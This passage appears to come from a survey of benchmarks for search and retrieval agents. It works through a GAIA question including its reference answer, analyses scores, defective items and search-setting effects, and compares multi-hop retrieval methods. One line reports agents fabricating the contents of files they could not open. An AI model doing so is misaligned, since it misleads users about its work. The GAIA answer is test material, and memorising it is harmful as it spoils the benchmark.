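### One Level 3 question, step by step

A question from the hardest level starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. It asks who spent the least time in space among the smaller astronaut's NASA Astronaut Group as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and for how many minutes. One route to the answer is:

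1. Open the archive page for that date, with a web browser. The photo comes from the Apollo 12 Moon landing.
2. Work out who is who, with image recognition. Alan Bean stands in front of the camera. The small figure is Pete Conrad, the photographer, whose reflection appears in Bean's visor.
3. Find Conrad's group, with a web search. NASA chose him in 1962 as one of the nine members of Group 2.
4. Look up how long each of the nine spent in space, with the browser. Elliot See drops out because he died in a plane crash before he could fly.
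5. Compare the other eight. The shortest total belongs to Ed White, whose only flight, Gemini 4, lasted 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes.
6. Convert to minutes, with a calculator or code: $4 \times 1440 + 60 + 56 = 5876$.
7. Write the surname and the number with a semicolon between them: "White; 5876".

Conrad and Group 2 are bridge entities, and steps 3 and 4 would fit in HotpotQA. The other steps have no counterpart in the Wikipedia benchmarks. An agent that confuses the two men in step 2 scores zero even if its arithmetic is correct, because it searches Bean's group, where William Anders has the shortest total time in space, six days on Apollo 8.

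The question as printed in the paper also asks for commas as thousands separators, so an agent that followed the instructions would write "5,876" in the last step. When a reader pointed this out, one of GAIA's creators replied that the instruction came from an older version of the dataset.

### Levels, checks and human scores

The annotators who wrote the questions started from a source they trusted to last, such as Wikipedia, and made sure that the answer was not on the internet in plain text and would not change over time. They then recorded the steps they took, the tools they used and the time they needed. The makers used those records to sort the questions into three levels:

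| Level | Rule of thumb | Questions | Good as first written | Human score | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tools, or one tool and at most 5 steps | 146 | 75% | 94% | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, with several tools | 245 | 68% | 92% | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 | 47% | 87% | 17.7 minutes |

The makers applied the rules loosely. The question about the acne trial is in Level 1, though its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes in a web browser to answer it. The levels also measure effort for people, which can differ from effort for machines. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent from the Chinese retailer JD.com, points out that recognizing a picture or operating a website is easy for a person but hard for a program. The agent's developers re-sorted the questions by how often their own system solved them.

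To catch ambiguous questions, two new annotators answered each of 623 drafts without seeing the writer's answer. A draft passed if both answers matched the writer's, or if one did and the other annotator had plainly made a mistake. 68% passed, and the makers repaired or dropped the rest. If all 466 final questions came from these drafts, about 40 were repaired. Fewer than half of the Level 3 drafts passed, so questions that chain many sources are evidently hard to pin down to a single answer. The makers estimate that each question took about two hours of annotators' time.

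The human scores come from the same check and cover only the drafts that passed. By definition, at least one of the two annotators answered each of those questions correctly, so the score could not fall below 50%. The 87% at Level 3 means that one of the two was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. Mialon and colleagues attribute most human mistakes to inattention, such as misreading or mistyping. The 92% average is therefore a fair estimate of how often a careful person gets a clear question right, but it leaves out the questions that confused people.

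### Scores in 2023

The 2023 baselines show how far models then were from this standard. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, an early agent that ran on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| A person reading the first page of search results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

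The best AI result, about 15% overall, depended partly on people choosing the tools. ChatGPT could not yet choose its own plugins (add-on tools from other companies), so for each question the researchers either switched on the mode that runs code or picked up to three plugins that seemed useful. They call the result an "oracle" estimate. AutoGPT, which did choose its own tools, got one of the 245 Level 2 questions right, fewer than GPT-4 with no tools.

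GPT-4 without tools answered some questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorized the intermediate facts. Although the answer to a question may not be published anywhere, the facts needed to work it out often are. In the NASA question, a model that has memorized the Apollo 12 photo and the members of Group 2 needs to find only White's flight time.

This effect has grown as models have improved. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on agents that rewrite their own instructions as they work, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved 26.7% of the public questions and GPT-4.1 solved 8.5%, counting a question as solved if either of two tries succeeded. An agent system built from the two models reached 32.7%, six points more than Gemini alone.

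### What a wrong answer reveals

On HotpotQA with ten paragraphs supplied, a wrong answer points to a reading or reasoning error, unless the reference answer is wrong. On GAIA, the error could also come from the search engine, the page reader, the image model, the code, the arithmetic or the wording of the answer. JoyAgent-JDGenie reports that changing only the search engine, from Google to Bing, lowered its score on the public questions from 75.2% to 58.8%. The report suggests that Google's date and location filters may explain the difference.

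An agent can lose a point over format even when all its work is right. In *MCP-Flow* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, an agent had to name a location from a script and answered "INT. THE CASTLE - DAY", where the reference was "THE CASTLE". The developers checked such cases by hand and accepted this answer, which a string comparison would have rejected.

Tasks with more steps give an agent more chances to fail. Successful GAIA runs in the logs of Pei and colleagues took 16.4 steps on average. If every step had to succeed, as in the calculation for MuSiQue's hops, an agent would need to get each one right 99.4% of the time to finish 90% of such tasks. Real agents can reach that completion rate with somewhat lower accuracy per step, because they can notice a mistake and try again.

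Agents often don't notice when something has gone wrong. Pei and colleagues found more than 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options. Some agents made up the contents of a file they couldn't open. Others searched for a baseball player's "walks" and never tried "base on balls", another name for the same statistic.

Search could matter for one Level 1 GAIA question, which asks how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had. HotpotQA could have included this plain two-hop question. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied a team of five cooperating agents that repeatedly answered it incorrectly. In the run they examined, the agents exchanged 71 messages, totaling more than 6,000 words, before giving a wrong answer. The developers the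 researchers interviewed found it hard to locate the mistake in logs of this length.

A GAIA run often contains more than one mistake. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses 117 recorded GAIA runs in which experts had marked every error. They found 570, about five per run, and rated 270 as high-impact. Fixing one high-impact error may not change the score if another still makes the answer wrong.

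A wrong answer therefore shows that the system as a whole failed on that try, but gives little evidence of which part caused the failure. To find the cause, a researcher has to read the log or swap one component at a time. Right answers need the same care, since GAIA does not score the steps that led to them. One of its makers wrote that a right answer without a good trace of the reasoning "doesn't mean much on this dataset".

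### Scores in 2026

When Epperson and colleagues wrote their paper, the best system scored around 35% on GAIA's hidden test questions. As of late July 2026, the top entry on the official leaderboard, dated 3 June, scored 93.36%. It comes from CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells chatbots and agents to businesses.

The split in use, as *XferAgent* (2026) gives it, is 165 public and 301 hidden questions, one question off the paper's. Most papers report results on the public questions, where scores are much lower:

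| System | Date | Questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | June 2026 | Hidden | 97.9 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 93.4 |
| *Agent Behavior as Code*, standard agent | October 2026 | Public | 86.8 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 76.4 |
| Leni, a company's agent | July 2026 | Public | 83.0 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 75.2 |
| JoyAgent-JDGenie | October 2025 | Public | 86.8 | 77.9 | 42.3 | 75.2 |
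| Best agent on Princeton's leaderboard | As cited in October 2026 | Public | 82.1 | 72.7 | 65.4 | 74.6 |

*Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) compares ways of programming agents, and the standard agent it used as a baseline scored highest on the public questions. The Leni figures come from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), which corrects an earlier company claim of 77.6%. The Princeton figure comes from *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard on which university researchers run the agents themselves.

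The four public scores are within two points, or three questions, of each other. Level 3 has only 26 public questions, so the 95% interval for Leni's 57.7% runs from 39% to 75%. The official leaderboard no longer ranks systems on the public questions. Its maintainers closed that table as "no longer informative", which is unsurprising because the answers are public.

In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company attributes its result to the software around the models. The system uses Claude for reasoning and Gemini for images, checks every action, and has fallbacks for when a page or tool fails. Fewer than six engineers built it in five months for about $30,000. The company counts 44 of the 49 Level 3 questions as correct, while the leaderboard's 87.76% corresponds to 43. Only 44 fits the overall total of 281 out of 301.

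At 93%, the system is about level with the human average of 92%, since the margin of error on 301 questions is nearly three points either way. The comparison favors the system in one respect, because the company refined it on the benchmark for months while the annotators answered each question once. It may also put the system at a disadvantage, because the hidden questions may include faulty ones, which the human scores leave out.

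JoyAgent-JDGenie scored 67.1% on the hidden questions, eight points lower than on the public ones, so the gap between 93% on hidden questions and 76% on public ones is not a sign that the hidden questions are easier. The CustomGPT.ai system is probably better built than the others, but without a single-try score for it on the public questions, the size of its advantage is unknown.

### Broken and outdated questions

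Mialon and colleagues predicted in 2023 that GAIA would decay as answers leaked into training data and web pages disappeared. They called static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

By 2025, users had opened at least five threads on GAIA's Hugging Face page to report wrong reference answers. *GAIA-Verified* (July 2026) audited all 165 public questions and judged 27 defective, correcting the reference answers to nine and removing the other 18. Most were defective because the web source had changed since 2023 or because the question, read literally, leads to a different answer from the recorded one. In a few cases the annotator was wrong. Two reference answers include an article such as "the", although GAIA's prompt tells models to leave articles out, so a model that follows the instructions fails those questions.

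One audit can't settle which questions are faulty, but if this one is right, a system that solved every sound question and missed all 27 defective ones would score 83.6%. Agents scoring in the low to mid 70s may therefore be failing only about one sound question in ten. Two teams that counted a question as solved if any of several tries succeeded got 82.4% and 83.0%, just below that score.

The same reasoning makes the 93% harder to interpret. If the hidden questions have the same share of defects, about 49 of them are faulty, and CustomGPT.ai's system, which missed only 20 questions, must have given the recorded answer to at least 29 faulty ones. It could have done so by consulting archived copies of changed pages or guessing what the question's writer had in mind. Alternatively, the hidden questions may have fewer defects, or the audit may have been too strict. Leaked answers are a less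 likely explanation, because the hidden answers are private and the company says it blocked its system from GAIA's own datasets, but they can't be ruled out. An audit of the hidden questions would settle much of this, but only the maintainers have the answers.

GAIA2, the successor released in 2025, doesn't use the live web. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent working in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts and files. The agent has to change things as well as find them, for example by adding a family to a birthday invitation. Some tools are designed to fail, and some instructions conflict so that the agent should ask for clarification. The simulation doesn't go out of date as web pages do, but it can't test whether an agent copes with the real web.

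## What may the model search, and how much does that change the score?

GAIA lets an agent use the whole web and any tool, while HotpotQA's distractor setting gives a model ten paragraphs and nothing to search. Researchers using the four Wikipedia benchmarks mostly choose something in between, and they also choose the search engine, how many passages it returns and how many searches the model may make. Changing one of these settings can change a score by more than the difference between competing methods.

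### From ten paragraphs to the whole web

| What the model can use | Typical size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The paragraphs supplied with the question | 10 or 20 paragraphs | Picking out and combining the right ones |
| A pool of the paragraphs supplied with all the test questions | 6,000 to 12,000 paragraphs for 1,000 questions | Finding evidence among mostly unrelated text |
| The first paragraph of every Wikipedia article | 5.2 million paragraphs | Many similar articles compete |
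| The text of Wikipedia from 2018 | 21 million passages | Some of the evidence is missing |
| Live Wikipedia through a limited interface | Every article, a few sentences at a time | The model has to name the right page |
| Live web search | The open web | Results change from month to month |
| Any tool | The open web, files and code | Every tool can fail |

The limited interface comes from ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The model has three actions. "Search" takes a name and returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article on it, or five similar titles if there is no such article. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. "Finish" submits the answer. This interface is deliberately weaker than an ordinary retriever, to make the model reason about which page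 to open.

Later papers mostly use "ReAct" to mean the loop of reasoning and acting, and connect that loop to other search tools. *DeepSieve* (2025) runs ReAct as a baseline over a pooled corpus, while *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) runs a ReAct-style agent over the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Two scores labeled "ReAct" can therefore come from different search tools and corpora.

A pooled corpus is far smaller than either Wikipedia corpus in the table. The pools in *ConRAG*, each made from 1,000 test questions, have 9,811 passages for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue.

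A pool makes retrieval easier because it always contains the evidence and leaves out most of the competing paragraphs. A thousand HotpotQA questions come with 10,000 paragraphs, nearly all distinct, which gives a pool of 9,811. For any one question, about 9,800 of these belong to other questions, mostly on unrelated topics. The question's own distractors are still hard to tell apart from the evidence, because HotpotQA's makers chose them as the best keyword matches in all of Wikipedia. But a supporting paragraph that ranks 300th in a search of Wikipedia may rank tenth in the pool, because the pool leaves out nearly everything above it. The second search, for the bridge entity, is easier still, because the makers chose distractors that resemble the question rather than that entity.

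Kim and colleagues' method scored about seven EM points higher on HotpotQA when it searched a pool of the paragraphs supplied with the sampled questions than when it searched the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The pool grows with the sample. With 200 questions it contains about 2,000 paragraphs, so the scores are not comparable with those from a sample of 1,000 questions.

Even a single paper can use very different corpora for two benchmarks. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that checks each finding before it moves on. The caption of its results table gives a corpus of five million paragraphs for both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but according to the appendix, the MuSiQue corpus has only about 84,000, collected from the benchmark's own questions. Jeong and colleagues copied the scores of the six comparison systems from earlier papers.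 On MuSiQue, four of those scores are between 8.6 and 12.3 EM, and the other two are 31.2 and 34.2. Different corpora could account for much of that gap. Retrieval can still fail on a small corpus, and Jeong and colleagues traced about 76% of their agent's MuSiQue failures to searches that did not return the evidence.

### Missing pages in the 2018 Wikipedia

Many papers on search agents, including Search-R1, use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that this copy lacks 295,331 of the documents marked as supporting evidence in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Of the 9,000 training questions the paper sampled, 3,321 (37%) depended on missing evidence.

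They added the missing documents and tested the same trained agents on both versions. These are the exact-match scores of the agent they trained with Search-R1's method, starting from Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | 2018 Wikipedia | With missing documents added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 46.0 | 70.6 | +24.6 |
| HotpotQA | 50.8 | 57.9 | +7.2 |
| MuSiQue | 21.5 | 27.0 | +5.6 |
| Bamboogle | 49.0 | 47.0 | −2.0 |

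Zhao and colleagues compared four training methods. On 2WikiMultihopQA, repairing the corpus raised each of the four agents' scores by 20 to 25 points, while the best and worst agents were 5.3 points apart on the repaired corpus.

The dates probably explain part of the problem with 2WikiMultihopQA. It uses Wikipedia from around the start of 2020, so some of its articles didn't exist in 2018. HotpotQA's paragraphs are from 2017, so there must be another cause. Editors may have deleted or renamed some of the articles, or the software that prepared the 2018 copy may have dropped them. Bamboogle has no marked supporting documents, so the repair added nothing for it. A two-point change on its 125 questions could easily be chance.

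The repair slightly favors the benchmarks, because every added document is evidence for some question. But the additions make up only 1% to 2% of the corpus, whereas a pool consists entirely of benchmark paragraphs. A score in the 40s on 2WikiMultihopQA with the 2018 corpus is better than it looks, because the agent often has to rely on memory, a guess or a chance mention in another article.

### Which search engine?

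Local retrievers are mostly of two kinds. Keyword retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the query, usually with a formula called BM25:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in passage $d$, $|d|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average passage length, and $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rare words. $k_1$ limits the credit for repeating a word, and $b$ controls the penalty for long passages. Dense retrievers instead use a neural network to turn the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning. They return the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Search-R1 uses a dense retriever called E5.

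Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, followed up on Search-R1 by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with four search engines over the 2018 Wikipedia. One engine returned random passages. Two used E5, one comparing the query with every passage and one using a faster approximate search. Each agent took the test with the engine it had trained with:

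| Search engine | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 21.7 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 23.4 |
| BM25 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 13.7 | 28.0 |
| E5, approximate | 37.2 | 28.7 | 13.7 | 40.0 |
| E5, exact | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 42.4 |

Approximate search lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score by 9.5 points, leaving the agent less than two points above one that saw only random passages. A paper could easily omit whether its search was exact or approximate, since both engines use the same E5 model. The better engine also depends on the benchmark. BM25 beat approximate E5 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but lost by 12 points on Bamboogle. A likely reason is that most questions in the first two contain names, which are rare words that BM25 weights heavily, while Bamboogle's questions often describe a thing without naming it, as in "the first spacecraft to approach Uranus".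 Each row in the table comes from a separate training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

To avoid that problem, Jin and colleagues also took the agent trained with exact E5 and changed only the engine it used in the test. This time they included live Google Search. Besides Bamboogle, they tested SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

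| Test-time search engine | Bamboogle | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.2 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| E5, exact | 42.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Google | 56.0 | 60.3 | 29.3 |

Switching from BM25 to Google raised the same model's Bamboogle score by 24.8 points, or 31 more correct answers out of 125. Switching from E5 to Google raised it by 13.6 points, or 17 answers. GPQA scores barely changed, which fits the idea that GPQA tests scientific reasoning more than looking things up. Two other agents, trained with BM25 and approximate E5, also did best on Bamboogle with Google. The web is larger and newer than the 2018 Wikipedia, and it may also contain copies of the test questions.

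A better search engine should help a model less if the model learned more facts in training. Llama 3 70B, for example, gained only about seven points on Bamboogle from searching with Google.

Once the search engine is reasonably good, switching to another usually changes the score less. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training a retriever for search agents, held three agents fixed and swapped their retrievers. Averaged over seven datasets, the new retriever beat the next best by about 3.2 points on the agent trained alongside it and by about two points on the other two. Retrievers designed for ordinary RAG did not consistently beat general-purpose ones.

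An agent can also work without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches the raw text files with terminal commands, as a programmer would search a folder. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) compared this with ordinary retrieval on MuSiQue:

| Way of searching | Found a needed page (%) | EM | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 66.0 | 7.8 | 1 |
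| One dense search | 82.6 | 11.0 | 1 |
| Repeated BM25 searches | 86.7 | 20.9 | 78 |
| Repeated dense searches | 79.4 | 20.5 | 71 |
| Terminal commands on the raw text | 93.2 | 26.9 | 39 |

With one search, the dense retriever scored 3.2 points higher than BM25, but with repeated searches the two were level. An agent that can rewrite its query depends less on how well the retriever handles the first one. Repeating the search added 9.5 to 13 points, several times the difference between the retrievers, but took more than 70 times as many model calls.

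### Passages per search

Search-R1 returns three passages per search. In an appendix to that paper, Jin and colleagues retrained the agent with one and with five:

| Passages per search | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3 | 29.6 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 34.3 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 40.0 |

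The model did worse with five passages than with three on all four multi-hop benchmarks, but almost equally well on Natural Questions, a single-hop set (47.9 and 48.0). Jin and colleagues suggest that extra irrelevant passages confuse the model and may teach it during training to ignore what it retrieves. The setup's cap of 500 tokens (word pieces) on retrieved text may also limit what extra passages can add, because five 100-word passages exceed it. If the cap also applied to this run, the model didn't receive all of the fourth and fifth passages.

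*ConRAG*, which prompts its model without training it, found no such peak. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points from one passage to three and by another 1.1 from three to five. Ten passages were 2.3 points better than three but doubled the text the model processed. So the best number of passages depends on the model and on whether training has fixed its behavior. Comparing all methods at three passages may therefore favor some of them.

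### Turn limits

Turn limits vary as much as corpora do. Search-R1 allows four actions, *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) allows 12, and Jeong and colleagues allow 20 steps on HotpotQA and 25 on MuSiQue. Searches also return different things. In Search-R1, a search returns text immediately, while in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* it returns up to ten titles, and the agent needs another turn to read the paragraphs, up to six at a time.

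Zhao and colleagues trained agents under one limit and tested them under others. The scores below are average EM over the four Wikipedia benchmarks and PopQA, a set of single-hop questions. GiGPO is a training method that gives credit to individual steps as well as to the final answer:

| Training method | Limit in training | Tested with 4 turns | Tested with 8 turns | Tested with 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
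| Search-R1 | 4 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| Search-R1 | 8 | 21.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Search-R1 | 32 | 22.1 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| GiGPO | 8 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 43.3 |

Raising the turn limit above the one used in training had almost no effect, but lowering it could halve the score. The second agent in the table fell from 50.9 to 25.4 on HotpotQA when its limit dropped from eight turns to four. It had learned to take about four turns per question on average, so the lower limit must have cut off many of its searches before it could answer. The GiGPO agent usually took one or two turns, so it lost nothing. A tight limit therefore penalizes agents that search thoroughly, and researchers who test someone else's agent under their own limit can make it look much weaker than it is.

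Zhao and colleagues conclude that eight searches are almost always enough for these benchmarks. That holds for their trained agents, but others search more. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026), which provides a standard offline Wikipedia for testing agents, measured how often Qwen3.5-9B searched:

| Benchmark | Average searches per question | Share of questions with a submitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 3.4 | 96.8% |
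| HotpotQA | 5.2 | 87.8% |
| Bamboogle | 5.6 | 90.4% |
| MuSiQue | 8.8 | 73.3% |

The agent failed to submit an answer for more than a quarter of MuSiQue questions. A limit of four searches would cut this agent off often on MuSiQue but much less often on 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Telling the model not to use its memory

Search-R1's prompt lets the model answer from memory, but Zhao and colleagues' prompt tells it to base its answer strictly on the retrieved text. They did not compare the two instructions, but their training logs suggest that the strict one has limited effect. With the 2018 Wikipedia, the agent trained with Search-R1's method tried each question eight times. Of the 3,321 questions with missing evidence, it answered 1,697 correctly at least once and 831 correctly all eight times. A few of those answers may have come from other articles that mention the same fact, and some from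 guessing between two options. Much of the rest probably came from memory, and the training rewarded those answers like any others.

### Fixed corpus or live web?

With a fixed corpus, another team can repeat a test and find out why a score differs. *ConRAG* found that the HotpotQA pool in an earlier paper differed in size from the published files, and reran that paper's method on the published pool. The method scored 54.1 instead of the reported 54.8, so the mismatch hardly mattered. A test that searched the live web can't be rerun this way, because the web has since changed. A fixed corpus is also cheaper to search. Zhao and colleagues ran about 100 experiments and could not afford to repeat them with paid web search.

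These advantages mostly apply within a single paper. A comparison is fair if every method searches the same passages with the same engine and those passages contain the evidence. Across papers, "HotpotQA with retrieval" may mean searching 9,811 paragraphs or 5.2 million. Zhao and colleagues make a similar complaint about GAIA, which fixes the questions but leaves each team to build its own search environment.

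Searching the live web is closer to what people use agents for, and an agent that does well on a pool of 10,000 paragraphs may do badly there. But a live score also depends on the search engine (JoyAgent-JDGenie scored lower on GAIA with Bing), the date, and any answers that have leaked online. A live test is therefore good evidence of what a whole system could do at the time, but weak evidence that one method beats another, unless the same team ran both with the same engine in the same period.

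One compromise is to restrict a live search engine to a known source. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gave agents a commercial search engine, Perplexity, that returned only English Wikipedia pages, up to 20 per query. It compared them with its own method, which writes its query before seeing any results and searches a fixed corpus of 25.6 million Wikipedia documents. On hard questions adapted from BrowseComp, the fixed-corpus method found more of the needed pages at every cutoff the researchers tested. Google's large lead over E5 on Bamboogle may therefore come as much from searching the wider web as from using a better search engine.

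## Do retrieval methods rank the same on every benchmark?

The ranking of retrieval methods can depend on the benchmark, even when the methods search the same corpus. A 2024 study compared a single search, repeated searches guided by reasoning, and a search over a graph of entities, and their ranking was different on each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

### How the three methods search

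A single search that uses the question as the query often misses the second hop. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The Wikipedia text about this roller coaster doesn't name the country, so a system has to search again for the ride's maker, Mack Rides.

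Their method, IRCoT, alternates between searching and reasoning:

1. Search with the question and keep the best few paragraphs.
2. Have the model write the next sentence of its reasoning, such as "Lost Gravity was made by Mack Rides".
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps.
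5. Give the whole collection to a model that answers the question from scratch.

HippoRAG (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does most of its linking between facts before it receives a question. A language model extracts facts from every passage as triples, such as (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira). The names and phrases become the nodes of a graph, and the triples become its edges. HippoRAG also links phrases with similar meanings, so that two spellings of a name connect.

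When a question arrives, the model picks out the names in it, and the system matches each name to a node. It then runs Personalized PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to its starting points. At each step the walk jumps back to the question's nodes with probability one half, and otherwise follows an edge. Let $s$ be the starting probabilities, with more weight on phrases that occur in few passages, and let $W$ move probability along the edges. The share of time $\pi$ that the walk spends at each node satisfies

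$$\pi = \tfrac12\, s + \tfrac12\, W\pi, \qquad \mathrm{score}(p) = \sum_i c_{ip}\,\pi_i,$$

where $c_{ip}$ is the number of times phrase $i$ occurs in passage $p$. For the question "In which district was Alhandra born?", the walk starts at Alhandra, a Portuguese footballer, and reaches Vila Franca de Xira. The passage on that town never mentions him, but it ranks second, and it gives the answer, Lisbon.

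IRCoT also finds this passage, but retrieval for 1,000 questions cost $1 to $3 with IRCoT and about $0.10 with HippoRAG. HippoRAG has to build its graph first, which cost about $15 for 10,000 passages.

### Three benchmarks, three orders

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 questions per benchmark, over pools of the supplied paragraphs. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The single search used ColBERTv2, a dense retriever. Recall@5 is the share of a question's supporting paragraphs that appear in the top five results, averaged over questions:

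| Method | HotpotQA recall@5 | HotpotQA F1 | 2Wiki recall@5 | 2Wiki F1 | MuSiQue recall@5 | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 79.3 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 26.4 |
| IRCoT | 82.0 | 58.4 | 74.4 | 45.1 | 53.7 | 30.5 |
| HippoRAG | 77.7 | 55.0 | 89.1 | 59.5 | 51.9 | 29.8 |
| IRCoT searching with HippoRAG | 83.0 | 59.2 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 57.6 | 33.3 |

HippoRAG beat the single search by 21 points of recall on 2WikiMultihopQA and by less than three on MuSiQue, but it came last on HotpotQA. IRCoT's lead over HippoRAG on MuSiQue, 0.7 points of F1, could easily be chance, unlike HippoRAG's lead on 2WikiMultihopQA. Using HippoRAG as IRCoT's search tool gave the best scores on all three benchmarks.

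The HippoRAG paper attributes the method's large gain on 2WikiMultihopQA partly to the benchmark's "entity-centric design". HippoRAG extracts triples from the paragraphs, and these resemble the Wikidata triples used to create the questions.

For HotpotQA, the paper gives two reasons. First, the distractors match the question less well than a typical supporting paragraph does, so the benchmark needs less linking between passages and a single search can often find both supporting paragraphs. Second, wording shared by the question and the answer sentence, as in the Oberoi example, also helps the search.

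HippoRAG also ignores most of a question's wording because it searches only from names. This hurts its results on MuSiQue too, where the reworded questions often describe things without naming them. One question asks when "one internet browser's version of Windows 8" became accessible. HippoRAG extracted only "Windows 8", so nothing steered the walk toward passages about browsers. Limits of this kind caused 48 of the 100 MuSiQue errors the researchers examined. When they averaged HippoRAG's scores with the dense retriever's for questions whose names had no close match in the graph, recall on HotpotQA rose to 80.0, just above the single search's recall.

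### A stronger single search changes the order

A year later, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, reran HippoRAG against a much stronger dense retriever, NV-Embed-v2, and introduced a successor, HippoRAG 2. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers:

| Method | HotpotQA recall@5 | HotpotQA F1 | 2Wiki recall@5 | 2Wiki F1 | MuSiQue recall@5 | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
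| Single search, NV-Embed-v2 | 94.5 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 61.5 | 69.7 | 45.7 |
| HippoRAG, rerun | 77.3 | 63.5 | 90.4 | 71.8 | 53.2 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.3 | 75.5 | 90.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 48.6 |

HippoRAG's recall hardly changed, although the rerun used NV-Embed-v2 and a newer language model. It uses the retriever only to match names and phrases, so a better one helps little. The single search gained 15 points on HotpotQA and 20 on MuSiQue, where HippoRAG's small lead became a 16-point deficit. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the single search gained only eight points, probably because the answer paragraph there never mentions the name in the question.

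HippoRAG 2 goes back to using the whole question in the search, comparing it with complete triples instead of single names. It also adds every passage to the graph as a node. A language model discards any irrelevant triples among the top five. The walk starts from the phrases in the remaining triples and from every passage, each given a small weight based on its similarity to the question. If no triples remain, the system uses ordinary dense search instead.

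Matching names works much better on 2WikiMultihopQA than on MuSiQue or HotpotQA. When the researchers returned HippoRAG 2 to matching only the names in the question, recall@5 rose slightly on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 90.4 to 91.2, but fell from 74.7 to 53.8 on MuSiQue and from 96.3 to 78.8 on HotpotQA. Someone who developed a retriever on 2WikiMultihopQA alone would have kept the name-matching version, which does much worse on the other two benchmarks.

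*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares a dense retriever with five graph-based ones, using the same search agents and equal search budgets. Letting the agents search several times narrowed the gap between dense and graph-based retrieval, but graph-based retrieval kept an advantage on complex multi-hop questions.

### Method papers from 2026

*ConRAG* compares its own method with 13 others on all three benchmarks. The method builds a graph of entities and relations, splits the question into steps, and inserts each step's answer into the next query. The scores below are the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer. LogicRAG splits the question into dependent steps without a graph, and Youtu-GraphRAG combines a graph with an agent that splits the question:

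| Method | Answering model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | GPT-4o-mini | 43.2 | 43.0 | 20.3 |
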